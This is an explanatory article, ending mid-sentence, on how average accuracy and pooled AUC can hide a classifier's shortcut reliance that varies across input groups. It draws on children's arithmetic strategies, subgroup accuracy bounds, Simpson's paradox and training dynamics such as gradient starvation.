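# How average scores hide shortcut reliance that varies with the input

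## Intended mechanisms, shortcuts and regimes

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a trained model relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, instead of on what makes the answer right. The standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. A model might use this shortcut in only some photographs and recognise cows by shape in the rest. Its accuracy averaged over all the photographs can equal that of a model that always uses shape, so researchers need to divide the inputs into groups and examine each group separately to tell the two models apart.

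### What a test score measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. Its developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels, so they don't write the classification rule themselves. Beforehand, they set aside a random portion of the examples as a test set, which the procedure doesn't use. The model's accuracy is the fraction of test examples that it labels correctly.

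Holding data out guards against memorisation, which doesn't help on new examples, but it guards against little else. Because the split is random, the training and test sets come from the same source and share its accidental patterns. (Statisticians call such test data "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.) If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, so does nearly every cow in the test set, and a model that detects grass instead of cows will still score well.

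In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the survey usually cited for this problem, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned location. At least three rules would have solved the original task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on pictures of the original kind, so further testing on such pictures cannot separate them.

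Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a solution that works on the training data and on i.i.d. test data but fails on data that differ from these in some systematic way. The intended solution works on all three. They concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". This seems right, since nothing in the star and moon pictures makes shape more correct than location, and people bring that preference themselves.

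Their survey also has a case with more at stake. A classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals, then did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and a hospital's usual rate of pneumonia was enough for a reasonably good guess. The survey sets this beside a story about laboratory rats that seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls and were in fact smelling the paint. (The rats come from a personal communication, so they are an anecdote, though a good one.)

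Geirhos and colleagues conclude from such cases that researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain the result. They adapted this maxim from a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animal behaviour. It is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it is too blunt for judging a whole model, because a model may have the ability and use it on only some inputs.

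### The terms

Someone deciding whether a carton of milk has gone off can illustrate all the vocabulary.

The *intended mechanism* is the way of reaching the answer that the model's makers want and expect to keep working in use. For deciding whether to throw milk away, it is smelling the milk. A *cue* is a feature of the input that correlates with the right answer in the data but doesn't make it right, such as the date on the carton. Many papers call this a "spurious feature" or "spurious correlate". A *shortcut* is a rule that produces the answer from a cue, such as throwing the milk away if the date has passed.

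The shortcut gives the right answer on an *aligned input*, such as a sour carton a week past its date. It gives a wrong answer on a *conflict input*, such as a carton that soured before its date because it sat in a hot car.

A *regime* is a set of inputs on which the model reaches its answers by the same mechanism. Suppose the milk drinker checks the date whenever it is legible, and sniffs the milk only when the date is smudged. Cartons with legible dates form one regime, and cartons with smudged dates form another.

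It is easy to run regimes together with the aligned/conflict distinction, and they are different things. Whether a carton is aligned depends on the carton and the date rule, and would be the same for any drinker. Which regime it falls in depends on what this drinker does. A sour, legible, out-of-date carton gets the right verdict by the wrong route, and nobody could tell that from the verdict. (On a smudged carton the date rule cannot run at all, a separate matter that goes under the name of eligibility.)

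A more formal definition appears in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which deals with programs that predict how well an algorithm will perform on a given problem. It splits the input $z$ into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and places two conditions on how they relate to the target $y$:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}.$$

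The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it no longer does when the model is in use. Shortcut learning means relying on the spurious part.

The formal definition is precise but narrow. In the star and moon pictures, the shape fully determines the label, so location adds no information once the shape is known. Location therefore fails the first condition and doesn't count as spurious, even though it is what the network learned. The looser definition of a cue covers this case. The formal definition also treats reliance as a property of the whole predictor, so it can't describe a model that relies on the cue for some inputs and ignores it for others.

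### Using a shortcut everywhere, blending, and switching

Three quite different models can all "rely on grass".

One kind of model uses the shortcut on every input. It answers "cow" if there is grass and "not cow" otherwise, whatever the animal's shape. Theory shows that training can produce such a model. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network learning XOR (answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on) from data that also contain a simpler cue. The cue competes with the intended signal during training and eventually suppresses it. When the cue's correlation with the answer is as strong as possible, the cue inevitably dominates.

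Another model blends shape and grass in a single rule, so both count on every input. Suppose it rates how cow-like the shape is from 0 to 1, doubles that, adds 1 if there is grass, and answers "cow" when the total exceeds 1.5. Grass adds one point in every photograph that contains it, but whether that point changes the answer depends on how cow-like the shape is.

The last model switches between two regimes and uses only one mechanism in each. If it finds grass, it answers "cow" whatever the shape. If it finds no grass, it uses shape alone and answers "cow" when the shape rating is above 0.5.

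If the rating is 0.9 for a clear cow, 0.6 for a half-hidden cow and 0.1 for a horse, the three models behave as follows.

| Photograph | Grass everywhere | Blend | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cow on grass | right | right | right |
| Horse on sand | right | right | right |
| Clear cow on sand | wrong | right | right |
| Half-hidden cow on sand | wrong | wrong | right |
| Horse on grass | wrong | right | wrong |

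If the first two kinds of photograph make up nearly the whole test set, all three models score close to perfect. The conflict photographs separate the models only when each kind is scored separately rather than pooled, because the blend and the switch each get two of the three kinds right.

An average describes the switching model worst, since the model's overall accuracy need not equal its accuracy in either regime. Diagnosing it also differs from diagnosing a blend, where it makes sense to ask how much weight the model puts on grass. It is more useful to ask where a switching model uses grass, because it relies on grass entirely in one regime and not at all in the other, and a single weight would average the two.

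Blending and switching are not sharply distinct, because a blend can gradually become a switch if the weight on grass varies with the photograph. Finding both signals inside a network also doesn't show which of the two is happening. Deep Feature Reweighting, a popular method for repairing models that rely on cues, assumes that the network has learned the intended features as well as the spurious ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* describes this assumption as highly nontrivial and lacking theoretical support. Even where it holds, the network could be combining the two kinds of feature on every input or alternating between them.

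### How children add

Psychologists met the same problem decades earlier, in six-year-olds doing sums.

In the 1960s Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, gave 30 first graders every addition problem with a total of five or less, 21 problems in all, and timed the answers. The children made too few errors to analyse, so the times had to do the work. The researchers imagined a mental counter that a child can set to a starting number and then raise one step at a time. If setting the counter takes a time $\alpha$ and each step takes $\beta$, a problem that needs $x$ steps takes

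$$T = \alpha + \beta x.$$

The number of steps, $x$, depends on how the child counts. A child who starts from zero and counts out both numbers needs $x = m + n$ steps. A child who starts from the larger number and counts up by the smaller needs only $x = \min(m, n)$, so 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". Of the five versions Suppes and Groen compared, this "min" model fitted best, with a base time of 3.26 seconds and about 0.71 seconds more for each step.

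They assumed in their equation that all the children solved a given problem in the same way. They cautioned that a good fit did not justify concluding that children add by this mechanism. A model in which children look up answers in a mental table could make identical predictions, and different children might be using different methods.

The caution didn't last. *Strategic Competence* (Ostad, 1997), a review of research on arithmetic strategies, reports that Groen and Parkman found in 1972 that the smaller number was again the best predictor of first graders' times, and concluded that the children consistently used the min procedure. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) reports that the finding was replicated in Europe and North America, in standard and special education, and for individual children as well as groups.

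There were still grounds for suspicion. Groen and Parkman's own adult data at first looked like very fast min counting, but closer inspection suggested that adults recalled about 95 per cent of the answers from memory and counted for the rest. The cognitive scientist Allen Newell (1973), commenting on other experiments presented at a symposium, wrote: "Never average over methods." He warned that doing so yields garbage or, worse, "spurious regularity". One of his examples was a study of how fast people take in small numbers of objects at a glance. Each extra object seemed to add 66 milliseconds, but only 25 when the experimenter narrowed the data to a single subject and to trials on which that subject's eyes did not move. Researchers who asked children how they had added were also getting answers that did not fit the min model. Carpenter and Moser, whose 1982 study Ostad describes, found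 that first and second graders used the min procedure less than half the time.

Siegler combined the two kinds of evidence in his 1987 paper, *The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies*. For each problem, he recorded how long children aged five to seven took and how they said they had solved it. Averaged over all trials, solution times rose linearly with the smaller number, as before. Siegler remarks that he would have reached the usual conclusion if he had stopped there. But the children reported five different approaches, including recalling the answer and counting from one, and most children reported at least three. The children reported the min procedure on only 36 per cent of trials.

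He then split the times by reported method. On the trials where children said they had counted up from the larger number, the min model accounted for 86 per cent of the variance in solution times, a better fit than in the pooled data. On trials with any other reported method, it always accounted for less than 40 per cent. The model fit about a third of the trials very well and the rest poorly, but averaging had made it seem to fit them all well.

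The methods children used on different problems probably explain much of this. According to Siegler, children recalled answers mostly when both numbers were small, and counted from one mostly when both were large. Because recall is faster than counting from one, pooled times would rise with the smaller number even if no child ever used the min procedure.

The children's choices were also fairly sensible. On 9 + 1, the youngest children favoured counting up from nine, which takes a tenth as many steps as counting from one. On 5 + 5, counting up from five only halves the steps, and young children find each step harder when they start from an arbitrary number, so they more often counted from one.

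These are loose regimes. The problem affected how likely a child was to use each method but didn't determine which one the child used. Siegler and Campbell, in *Diagnosing Individual Differences in Strategy Choice Procedures*, note that a child may switch strategies within a few minutes. A standard image classifier is simpler because it performs the same computation every time for the same photograph. If it switches strategies, something in the photograph must determine the switch.

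In another respect the image classifier is harder to study than the children, because it outputs only a label, with no account of how it got there. Siegler could ask the children how they had solved each problem. Their reports were fallible. In a later study with Eric Jenkins, some children said they had counted from one just after audibly starting from the larger number. But the reports let Siegler sort the trials without using the solution times, which could then confirm the sorting.

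## Working out what an average can hide

Siegler could sort his trials because the children told him how they had added. Someone using a classifier may know only its overall accuracy, but they can use that and the size of a group to work out the lowest accuracy the model could have on that group.

### How low one group can go

Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by size. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the test set and the model gets a fraction $a_g$ of it right, then overall accuracy is

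$$A = \sum_g p_g a_g.$$

To see what $A$ implies about one group, lump all the others together. Let the group have share $p$ and accuracy $a$, and let the remaining inputs have accuracy $b$. Then $A = pa + (1-p)b$, which rearranges to

$$a = \frac{A - (1-p)\,b}{p}.$$

Nobody has measured $b$, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting $b = 1$ assumes that the model makes no errors outside the group, which gives the lowest possible $a$. Setting $b = 0$ gives the highest. Since $a$ is itself a fraction between 0 and 1,

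$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{A-(1-p)}{p}\right) \;\le\; a \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{A}{p}\right).$$

If a model is right on 96.2 per cent of a test set, its accuracy on a group that makes up 40 per cent of the set must be at least 90.5 per cent. The minimum is 62 per cent for a group that makes up 10 per cent of the set, and 24 per cent for one that makes up 5 per cent. If a group makes up no more than 3.8 per cent of the set, which is the model's error rate, the model could be wrong on every example in it.

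Duncan and Davis published bounds of this kind in 1953, as *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) recounts. They wanted to use district totals alone to infer how often the members of a group do something. Ansolabehere and Rivers (1995), in *Bias in Ecological Regression*, derive the bounds for elections, where ballots are secret but each precinct's result and racial make-up are public. The bounds need no assumptions about how anyone voted, and each end of the range matches some possible set of votes. Without such assumptions, however, the range can be wide. In a 1982 county election in South Carolina, black voters' support for the black candidate could have been anywhere from 17 to 68 per cent.

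Another of their examples is closer to a model test because illiteracy was rare in the 1930 US census, as errors are for a good classifier. State totals showed only that the illiteracy rate was between 0 and 17 per cent for foreign-born white people, a small group, and between 2 and 5 per cent for the rest of the population. The actual rates were 10 and 3.5 per cent. Similarly, high overall accuracy limits a model's error rate on a large group to a narrow range, but allows almost any error rate on a small one.

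### Cows and camels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a thought experiment in which most cows are photographed on grass and most camels in deserts, so a network can tell them apart by the landscape. In the invented version below, the model uses this shortcut only when the animal is far away, and relies on the animal's shape in close-ups. The test set has 1,000 photographs, and the background matches the animal in 95 per cent of them.

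| | Background matches | Background conflicts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-ups (model reads shape) | 553 of 570 (97.0%) | 29 of 30 (96.7%) | 582 of 600 (97.0%) |
| Distant shots (model reads background) | 380 of 380 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 380 of 400 (95.0%) |
| All | 933 of 950 (98.2%) | 29 of 50 (58.0%) | 962 of 1,000 (96.2%) |

A developer who splits the results by distance sees 97 and 95 per cent and has no reason to worry. Splitting by background gives 98.2 and 58 per cent, which is worrying, but the developer could wrongly conclude that the model relies on the background to some extent in every photograph. The 0 per cent appears only when the developer splits the results by both distance and background.

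Splitting the results by distance and by alignment separately is no substitute for splitting them by both at once. A second model could get all 570 aligned close-ups right but only 12 of the 30 conflicting ones, and in distant shots get 363 of 380 aligned and 17 of 20 conflicting. Its row and column totals would be the same as in the table, yet it would do poorly on conflicting close-ups. Those totals allow any number from 0 to 17 right answers among the 20 distant conflicting photographs.

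Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a starker example from research on fairness. In a population evenly and independently divided by race and sex, a classifier accepts all black men and all white women, and nobody else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women.

Checking literally every possible group is useless. As Kearns and colleagues point out, the inputs that a model gets wrong are themselves a group, and its accuracy on that group is always zero. This group also attains the lower bound. A group's low score is informative only if someone can describe the group without first looking at the errors.

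Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, handle this by fixing the attributes $Z$ that may define a group and the minimum share $\alpha$ of inputs that a group must contain. They train a second model to predict the first model's average loss (its error, for example) from $Z$. The worst subpopulation is then the fraction $\alpha$ of inputs with the highest predicted loss, with a correction that allows for mistakes in the prediction.

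In the cow and camel example, let $\alpha$ be 2 per cent. The worst subpopulation then has an error rate of 5 per cent if $Z$ is distance, 42 per cent if $Z$ is background, and 100 per cent if $Z$ includes both. The method can search combinations of attributes that nobody thought to list, provided the attributes themselves were recorded. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied much more across groups defined by age and race together than across groups defined by either one alone.

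(Many benchmarks report worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure over a stated list of groups. It depends on the list in the same way: 95 per cent over the two distances, 0 over the four cells.)

Some developers instead compute accuracy on cows and on camels separately and take the mean. This helps them detect a model that neglects a rare class. If 950 of 1,000 photographs showed cows, a model that always answered "cow" would score 95 per cent overall, but its class average would be only 50 per cent. The class average would not reveal the shortcut here, though. If the test set has 500 cows and 500 camels, and the 38 errors fall equally on both, each class scores 96.2 per cent and so does their average. Class labels don't record distance or background, so a distant cow in a desert is counted with all the other cows.

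### When the mix changes

The 96.2 per cent also depends on how often the background conflicts with the animal, and in the example that is 5 per cent of the time. If backgrounds matched only half the time at each distance, accuracy on close-ups would hardly move, at 96.8 per cent, while accuracy on distant shots would drop to 50. Overall accuracy would be

$$0.6 \times 96.8\% + 0.4 \times 50\% \approx 78\%.$$

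The model hasn't changed, and neither has its accuracy in any of the four cells. Only the weights have.

Compare it with a model that always goes by shape and is right on 98 per cent of close-ups and 93.5 per cent of distant shots, whatever the background. This model also scores 96.2 per cent on the original test set. If backgrounds conflicted only 1 per cent of the time, the switching model would win, with 97.8 per cent. If they conflicted half the time, it would lose by 18 points. The tie at 5 per cent is an accident of how someone collected the photographs, and it says nothing about which model to prefer in a place with a different mix. (Real new data may also change accuracy within the cells. How closely scores on old and new data go together across many models is a separate, empirical matter.)

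For the order to change like this, each model must be better somewhere. Simpson's paradox is stranger, because one side is better in every group and still worse overall. *Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (2017) gives a medical example, with the number of patients for whom each treatment succeeded:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
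| Treatment 2 | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Both treatments did worse in Study 2, and three-quarters of the patients on Treatment 1 were in Study 2. The difference between the totals therefore reflects the mix of patients as much as the treatments. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) retells a similar case from the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973, the university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones, but the gap largely disappeared within departments, because men and women had applied to different ones.

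The statistician Edward Simpson described such reversals in 1951 and didn't think them paradoxical. The name "Simpson's paradox" came in the 1970s, according to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025). A reversal can arise without contradiction because the two weighted averages being compared use different weights. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that a reversal is impossible when both use the same weights.

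If two models are tested on the same photographs and one has higher accuracy in every group, it also has higher accuracy overall, whatever the mix of groups. This may not hold when two developers each report a score from their own test set, since one set may contain far more close-ups. It also may not hold for measures that aren't weighted averages of group scores, such as F1. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) shows that a model with the better F1 averaged over samples can have the worse F1 on the dataset as a whole. F1 combines the fraction of a model's positive answers that are right with the fraction of actual positives that it finds.

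### Pooled AUC

Many classifiers output a score, and users later choose the threshold that turns it into a decision. The usual summary for such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

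Because the AUC is about pairs, pooling several groups brings in pairs whose members come from different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, split the pooled figure accordingly. Let $P_i$ and $N_i$ be the numbers of positives and negatives in group $i$, with totals $P$ and $N$. Let $\text{AUC}_{ij}$ be the probability that a positive from group $i$ outscores a negative from group $j$. Then

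$$\text{AUC} = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{P_i N_j}{P N}\, \text{AUC}_{ij}.$$

The terms with $i = j$ measure how well the model ranks examples within each group. The other terms compare examples from different groups, and they can outweigh the within-group terms.

Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, have a miniature example. Group 1 has positives scored 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative scored 0.4. Group 2 has a positive scored 0.6 and negatives scored 0.7 and 0.3. Of the nine positive–negative pairs, the model orders eight correctly, so the pooled AUC is 0.889. Inside group 2 it orders one pair of two correctly, which is no better than guessing. Only two of the nine pairs lie inside group 2, so its failure barely registers. (They note that two other common measures, the Brier score and log loss, do add up over groups as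 accuracy does.)

The pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospital systems scored higher on pooled test data than on X-rays from either of its two sources alone. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled data, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH's.

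Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH's. Based on Zech and colleagues' counts, about 73 per cent of all positive–negative pairs consist of a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia and an NIH X-ray without it. A model can order all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

To test the explanation directly, they also drew new sets of patients in which one source had about ten times the pneumonia rate of the other, while the overall rate stayed at 5 per cent. Networks trained on these sets did better on pooled test data than a network trained on sources with equal rates, but they did no better on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

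Some medical researchers now avoid pooling for this reason. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) reports an AUC for each group of patients and then combines them statistically, because an AUC over pooled patients could be higher just because the model can tell the groups apart. It includes only groups with at least thirty positive–negative pairs, since an AUC based on fewer is unstable.

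Scores calculated within each group can also hide differences in how a model ranks people across groups. Kallus and Zhou trained a model to predict reoffending from the data behind COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. Within-group AUCs were similar, at 0.737 for black defendants and 0.701 for white ones. But when a black defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a white defendant who committed a violent offence, the model ranked the black defendant as safer only 60 per cent of the time. With the races swapped, the figure was 81 per cent. These comparisons matter if courts rank everyone on one list.

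*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports three AUCs for each group when testing models that detect abusive comments. The first uses only comments that mention the group. The second compares harmless comments that mention the group with abusive comments that don't, and a low value means that the model tends to flag harmless mentions. The third compares abusive comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't, and a low value means that the model tends to miss abuse that mentions the group.

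Because of cross-group pairs, one score can also have a higher AUC than another in every group but a lower AUC overall, which cannot happen with accuracy on a shared test set. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs an example with three groups, each half positive. Score A ranks perfectly inside each group but orders examples from different groups by group alone, so it gets half of the cross-group pairs right. Score B gets 71 per cent of pairs right, both within and across groups. On a single group, A's AUC is 100 per cent. On an equal mix of two groups, half of the pairs are cross-group and A's AUC is 75 per cent, still above B's. On an equal mix of all three, two-thirds of the pairs are cross-group and A's AUC falls to 67 per cent, below B's 71.

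They then looked for reversals in real data, using 35 methods of scoring a language model's uncertainty on 11,019 answers to four sets of questions. In the half of the data they kept for confirmation, there were 239 pairs of methods in which one method beat the other on all four sets. In 66 of those pairs, some mix of the sets put the other method ahead. Only 13 of the 62 reversals found in the other half held up on the confirmation data under all three ways of marking answers as correct. A second study compared scores for detecting an image classifier's errors. In 15 of its 18 comparisons, one score won on all four types of image corruption, and none of the 15 reversed under any mix of the types.

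All 66 reversals disappeared when Movahhedrad and colleagues adjusted each method's scores to have roughly the same distribution on every question set. The adjustment preserves the ranking within each set, but it can remove real differences in risk between sets, which users may need if they have to rank everything on one list.

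## Why training produces models that mix mechanisms

A model with a good average score could still do badly on many small groups of inputs, and an evaluator can't check every group. Knowing how training produces shortcuts narrows the search, because training also affects which inputs a model will use them on.

### How the gradient shrinks

Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model's outputs fit the labels. The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the model's internal numbers, or weights, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With the logistic loss, the standard choice for two categories, each example pulls on the weights with a strength proportional to

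$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The margin $m$ is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence in the correct answer. The fraction equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer, so an example the model already gets right with confidence contributes very little to the gradient.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 photographs of cows and camels, and the background matches the animal in 90 of them. The model adds up two weighted features, background and shape. Background has size 1. Shape is always right but harder to extract, so it has size 0.2. Both weights start at zero, where each photograph pulls on a weight with a strength of 0.5 times the feature's size. The 90 matching photographs pull the background weight up and the other 10 pull it down, for a net pull of 40. All 100 pull the shape weight up with a strength of 0.1 each, for a total of 10. The background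 weight therefore grows four times as fast at first.

If we ignore the shape weight's slow growth, the background weight settles at about 2.2, where the model gives a probability of 90 per cent to the answer that the background indicates.

| Stage | Pull of each aligned photograph | Pull of each conflict photograph | Total pull on the shape weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Background learned | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
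| Conflict photographs memorised | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.36 |

At the second stage, half of the remaining pull comes from just ten photographs. By the last row, the model has learned to answer each of them correctly from a detail peculiar to that photograph, such as an odd cloud. The conflict photographs then no longer hold the background weight down, so it grows further. The row assumes a margin of 4 on every photograph, which leaves hardly any pull to teach the model about shape.

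If only one of the hundred photographs were a conflict photograph, instead of ten, the pull on the shape weight would drop to 0.4 as soon as the model had learned the background, before it had memorised anything.

Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for a simplified model of very wide networks, that strengthening one feature can weaken the trained network's response to another. One of its experiments uses two classes of points that only a curved boundary can separate. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight boundary can separate them, the network stops using the vertical axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting do not change this.

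### Memorising the exceptions

Memorisation can keep a model relying on a shortcut. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, simulated cows and camels whose backgrounds matched the animal in 90 per cent of training examples and half of test examples. When the inputs contained only the animal and the background, the model learned the background first, then shifted to the animal to fix its remaining errors, and did well on new mismatched examples. When each input also had its own random details, the model used them to fit the mismatched training examples and never shifted to the animal. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a linear model (one that adds up weighted features) gets every training example right but relies on the background for new ones.

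Memorisation alone therefore produces a model that uses the shortcut on every input except the training examples it has memorised, so it doesn't switch mechanisms on new inputs. This makes accuracy on conflict examples in the training set misleading. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the gap between high training accuracy and poor test accuracy on conflict examples to a small set of neurons that hardly affect the majority examples.

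To switch between mechanisms, a model must learn some of the intended one as well as the shortcut. Suppose that after training, the background contributes 4 to the score in the example above and shape contributes 1. The model still computes a single sum, but it behaves like a switch, because the background decides the answer wherever grass or sand is visible and shape decides it for a cow in front of a plain wall.

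A network can also keep the two mechanisms in separate parts. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations for *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, their study of a small network with a simple cue and a harder intended rule. With 10 per cent conflict examples, the cue suppressed the intended signal. With a larger share, some neurons took up the signal while others kept the cue. Such networks could eventually classify both aligned and conflict examples correctly, so a perfect score on conflict inputs doesn't show that the shortcut has gone. (They have a full proof only for very rare conflict examples.)

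### What makes a cue win

A feature's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a model will use it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data with an intended feature that was right 90 per cent of the time and a cue that was at most as reliable, then amplified the cue. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier, since some use of a cue is reasonable when the intended feature is imperfect.

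Networks relied more on the more available feature when both features were equally predictive. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. A cue that was right 85 per cent of the time and 64 times as strong as the other produced a clear bias, which grew with the depth of the network. Size had a similar effect in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where an image classifier relied more on the colour of the larger shape even when the colour of the smaller one was more predictive.

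Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a benchmark of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99 per cent predictive and made the background more predictive. As they did so, accuracy rose on aligned images and fell on conflict images, by much more than it would for the best classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on conflict images.

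Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to conflict with the proof by Bayat and colleagues. The likely explanation is that the synthetic inputs contained only the two features, so a linear model had no other details it could use to memorise exceptions.

Strength and reliability can be traded off against each other. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that a simplified network learns the cue faster at first when

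$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the cue and the intended feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of aligned examples. A cue five times as strong as the intended feature would have the head start even if it were right only 61 per cent of the time.

Noise in the intended feature also affects whether a model relies on the cue. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) explains this by counting the examples a model must memorise. A model that relies on the cue must memorise the conflict examples, while one that relies on a noisy intended feature must memorise every example that the noise makes misleading. When both features are equally easy to learn, training favours the cue only if conflict examples are few.

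### Two causes that remain in easy tasks

Models also rely on cues when the intended feature is perfectly reliable and simple. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) investigates why by analysing linear classifiers on tasks designed to be easy. It identifies two causes, which it calls geometric and statistical skews.

The geometric skew comes from the size of the weights. If training runs long enough on data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent approaches the classifier with the smallest weights that still gets every example right by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on image data that fitting more examples takes larger weights, perhaps because larger collections include harder cases. Using the cue for the aligned majority and the intended feature for the few conflict examples therefore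 takes smaller weights than fitting everything with the intended feature.

The statistical skew comes from the limited time that training runs. If a cue of size $B$ is right in a fraction $p$ of examples, the first steps push its weight by

$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B.$$

Later steps correct this only slowly, because the gradients have shrunk by then. The ratio of the cue's contribution to the intended feature's falls as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. The correction is even slower when the cue is more reliable. More training would eventually fix this problem but not the geometric one, because the classifier that training approaches in the limit still uses the cue.

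One experiment isolated the statistical skew in neural networks by including two copies of every image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that conflicted with it. The matching copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained without the duplicates. This happened both on handwritten digits and on small photographs with a coloured line.

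Models can do badly on images with a rare appearance even when the training data contains no obvious shortcut. In one experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 per cent when every test photograph was green. The researchers attribute the drop to a correlation, invisible to people, between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

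### Which layers are responsible

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained hybrid networks in which some blocks of layers learned from clean data and the others from data with a cue. If replacing the early blocks of a network trained with the cue with clean ones reduces its error, the original early blocks must have been encoding the cue. If error persists when the later blocks are replaced instead, the early blocks must have lost some of the intended feature.

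Across three image datasets and four network designs, earlier blocks mostly added the cue and later blocks mostly lost the intended feature. No single block could account for the shortcut. When gender was the cue for hair colour, however, about 60 per cent of the encoding occurred late in the network, in the fifth of six blocks.

When nearly all training images contained the cue, training only the final layer on clean data removed 67 to 88 per cent of the extra error caused by losing the intended feature. Much of that feature must therefore still have been present in the layer just below, even though the final layer wasn't using it. The networks may have learned it earlier, however, since all of them had previously trained on a large general collection of photographs.

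One network trained on Waterbirds made more errors as conflicts became rarer in its training data. Its error rate on clean test images was 2.1 per cent after clean training, 8.5 per cent when one training image in 16 kept a random background, and 18.2 per cent when only one in 128 did.

### Recalling and reasoning

In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that people and language models also mix strategies. Their tasks require combining comparisons, such as inferring that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C. A solver can recall a familiar ranking (the geometric strategy) or work through the given statements step by step (the algebraic strategy). When items are far apart in the ranking, recall should be more accurate because the items are easier to tell apart, while step-by-step reasoning should be less accurate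 because it takes more steps.

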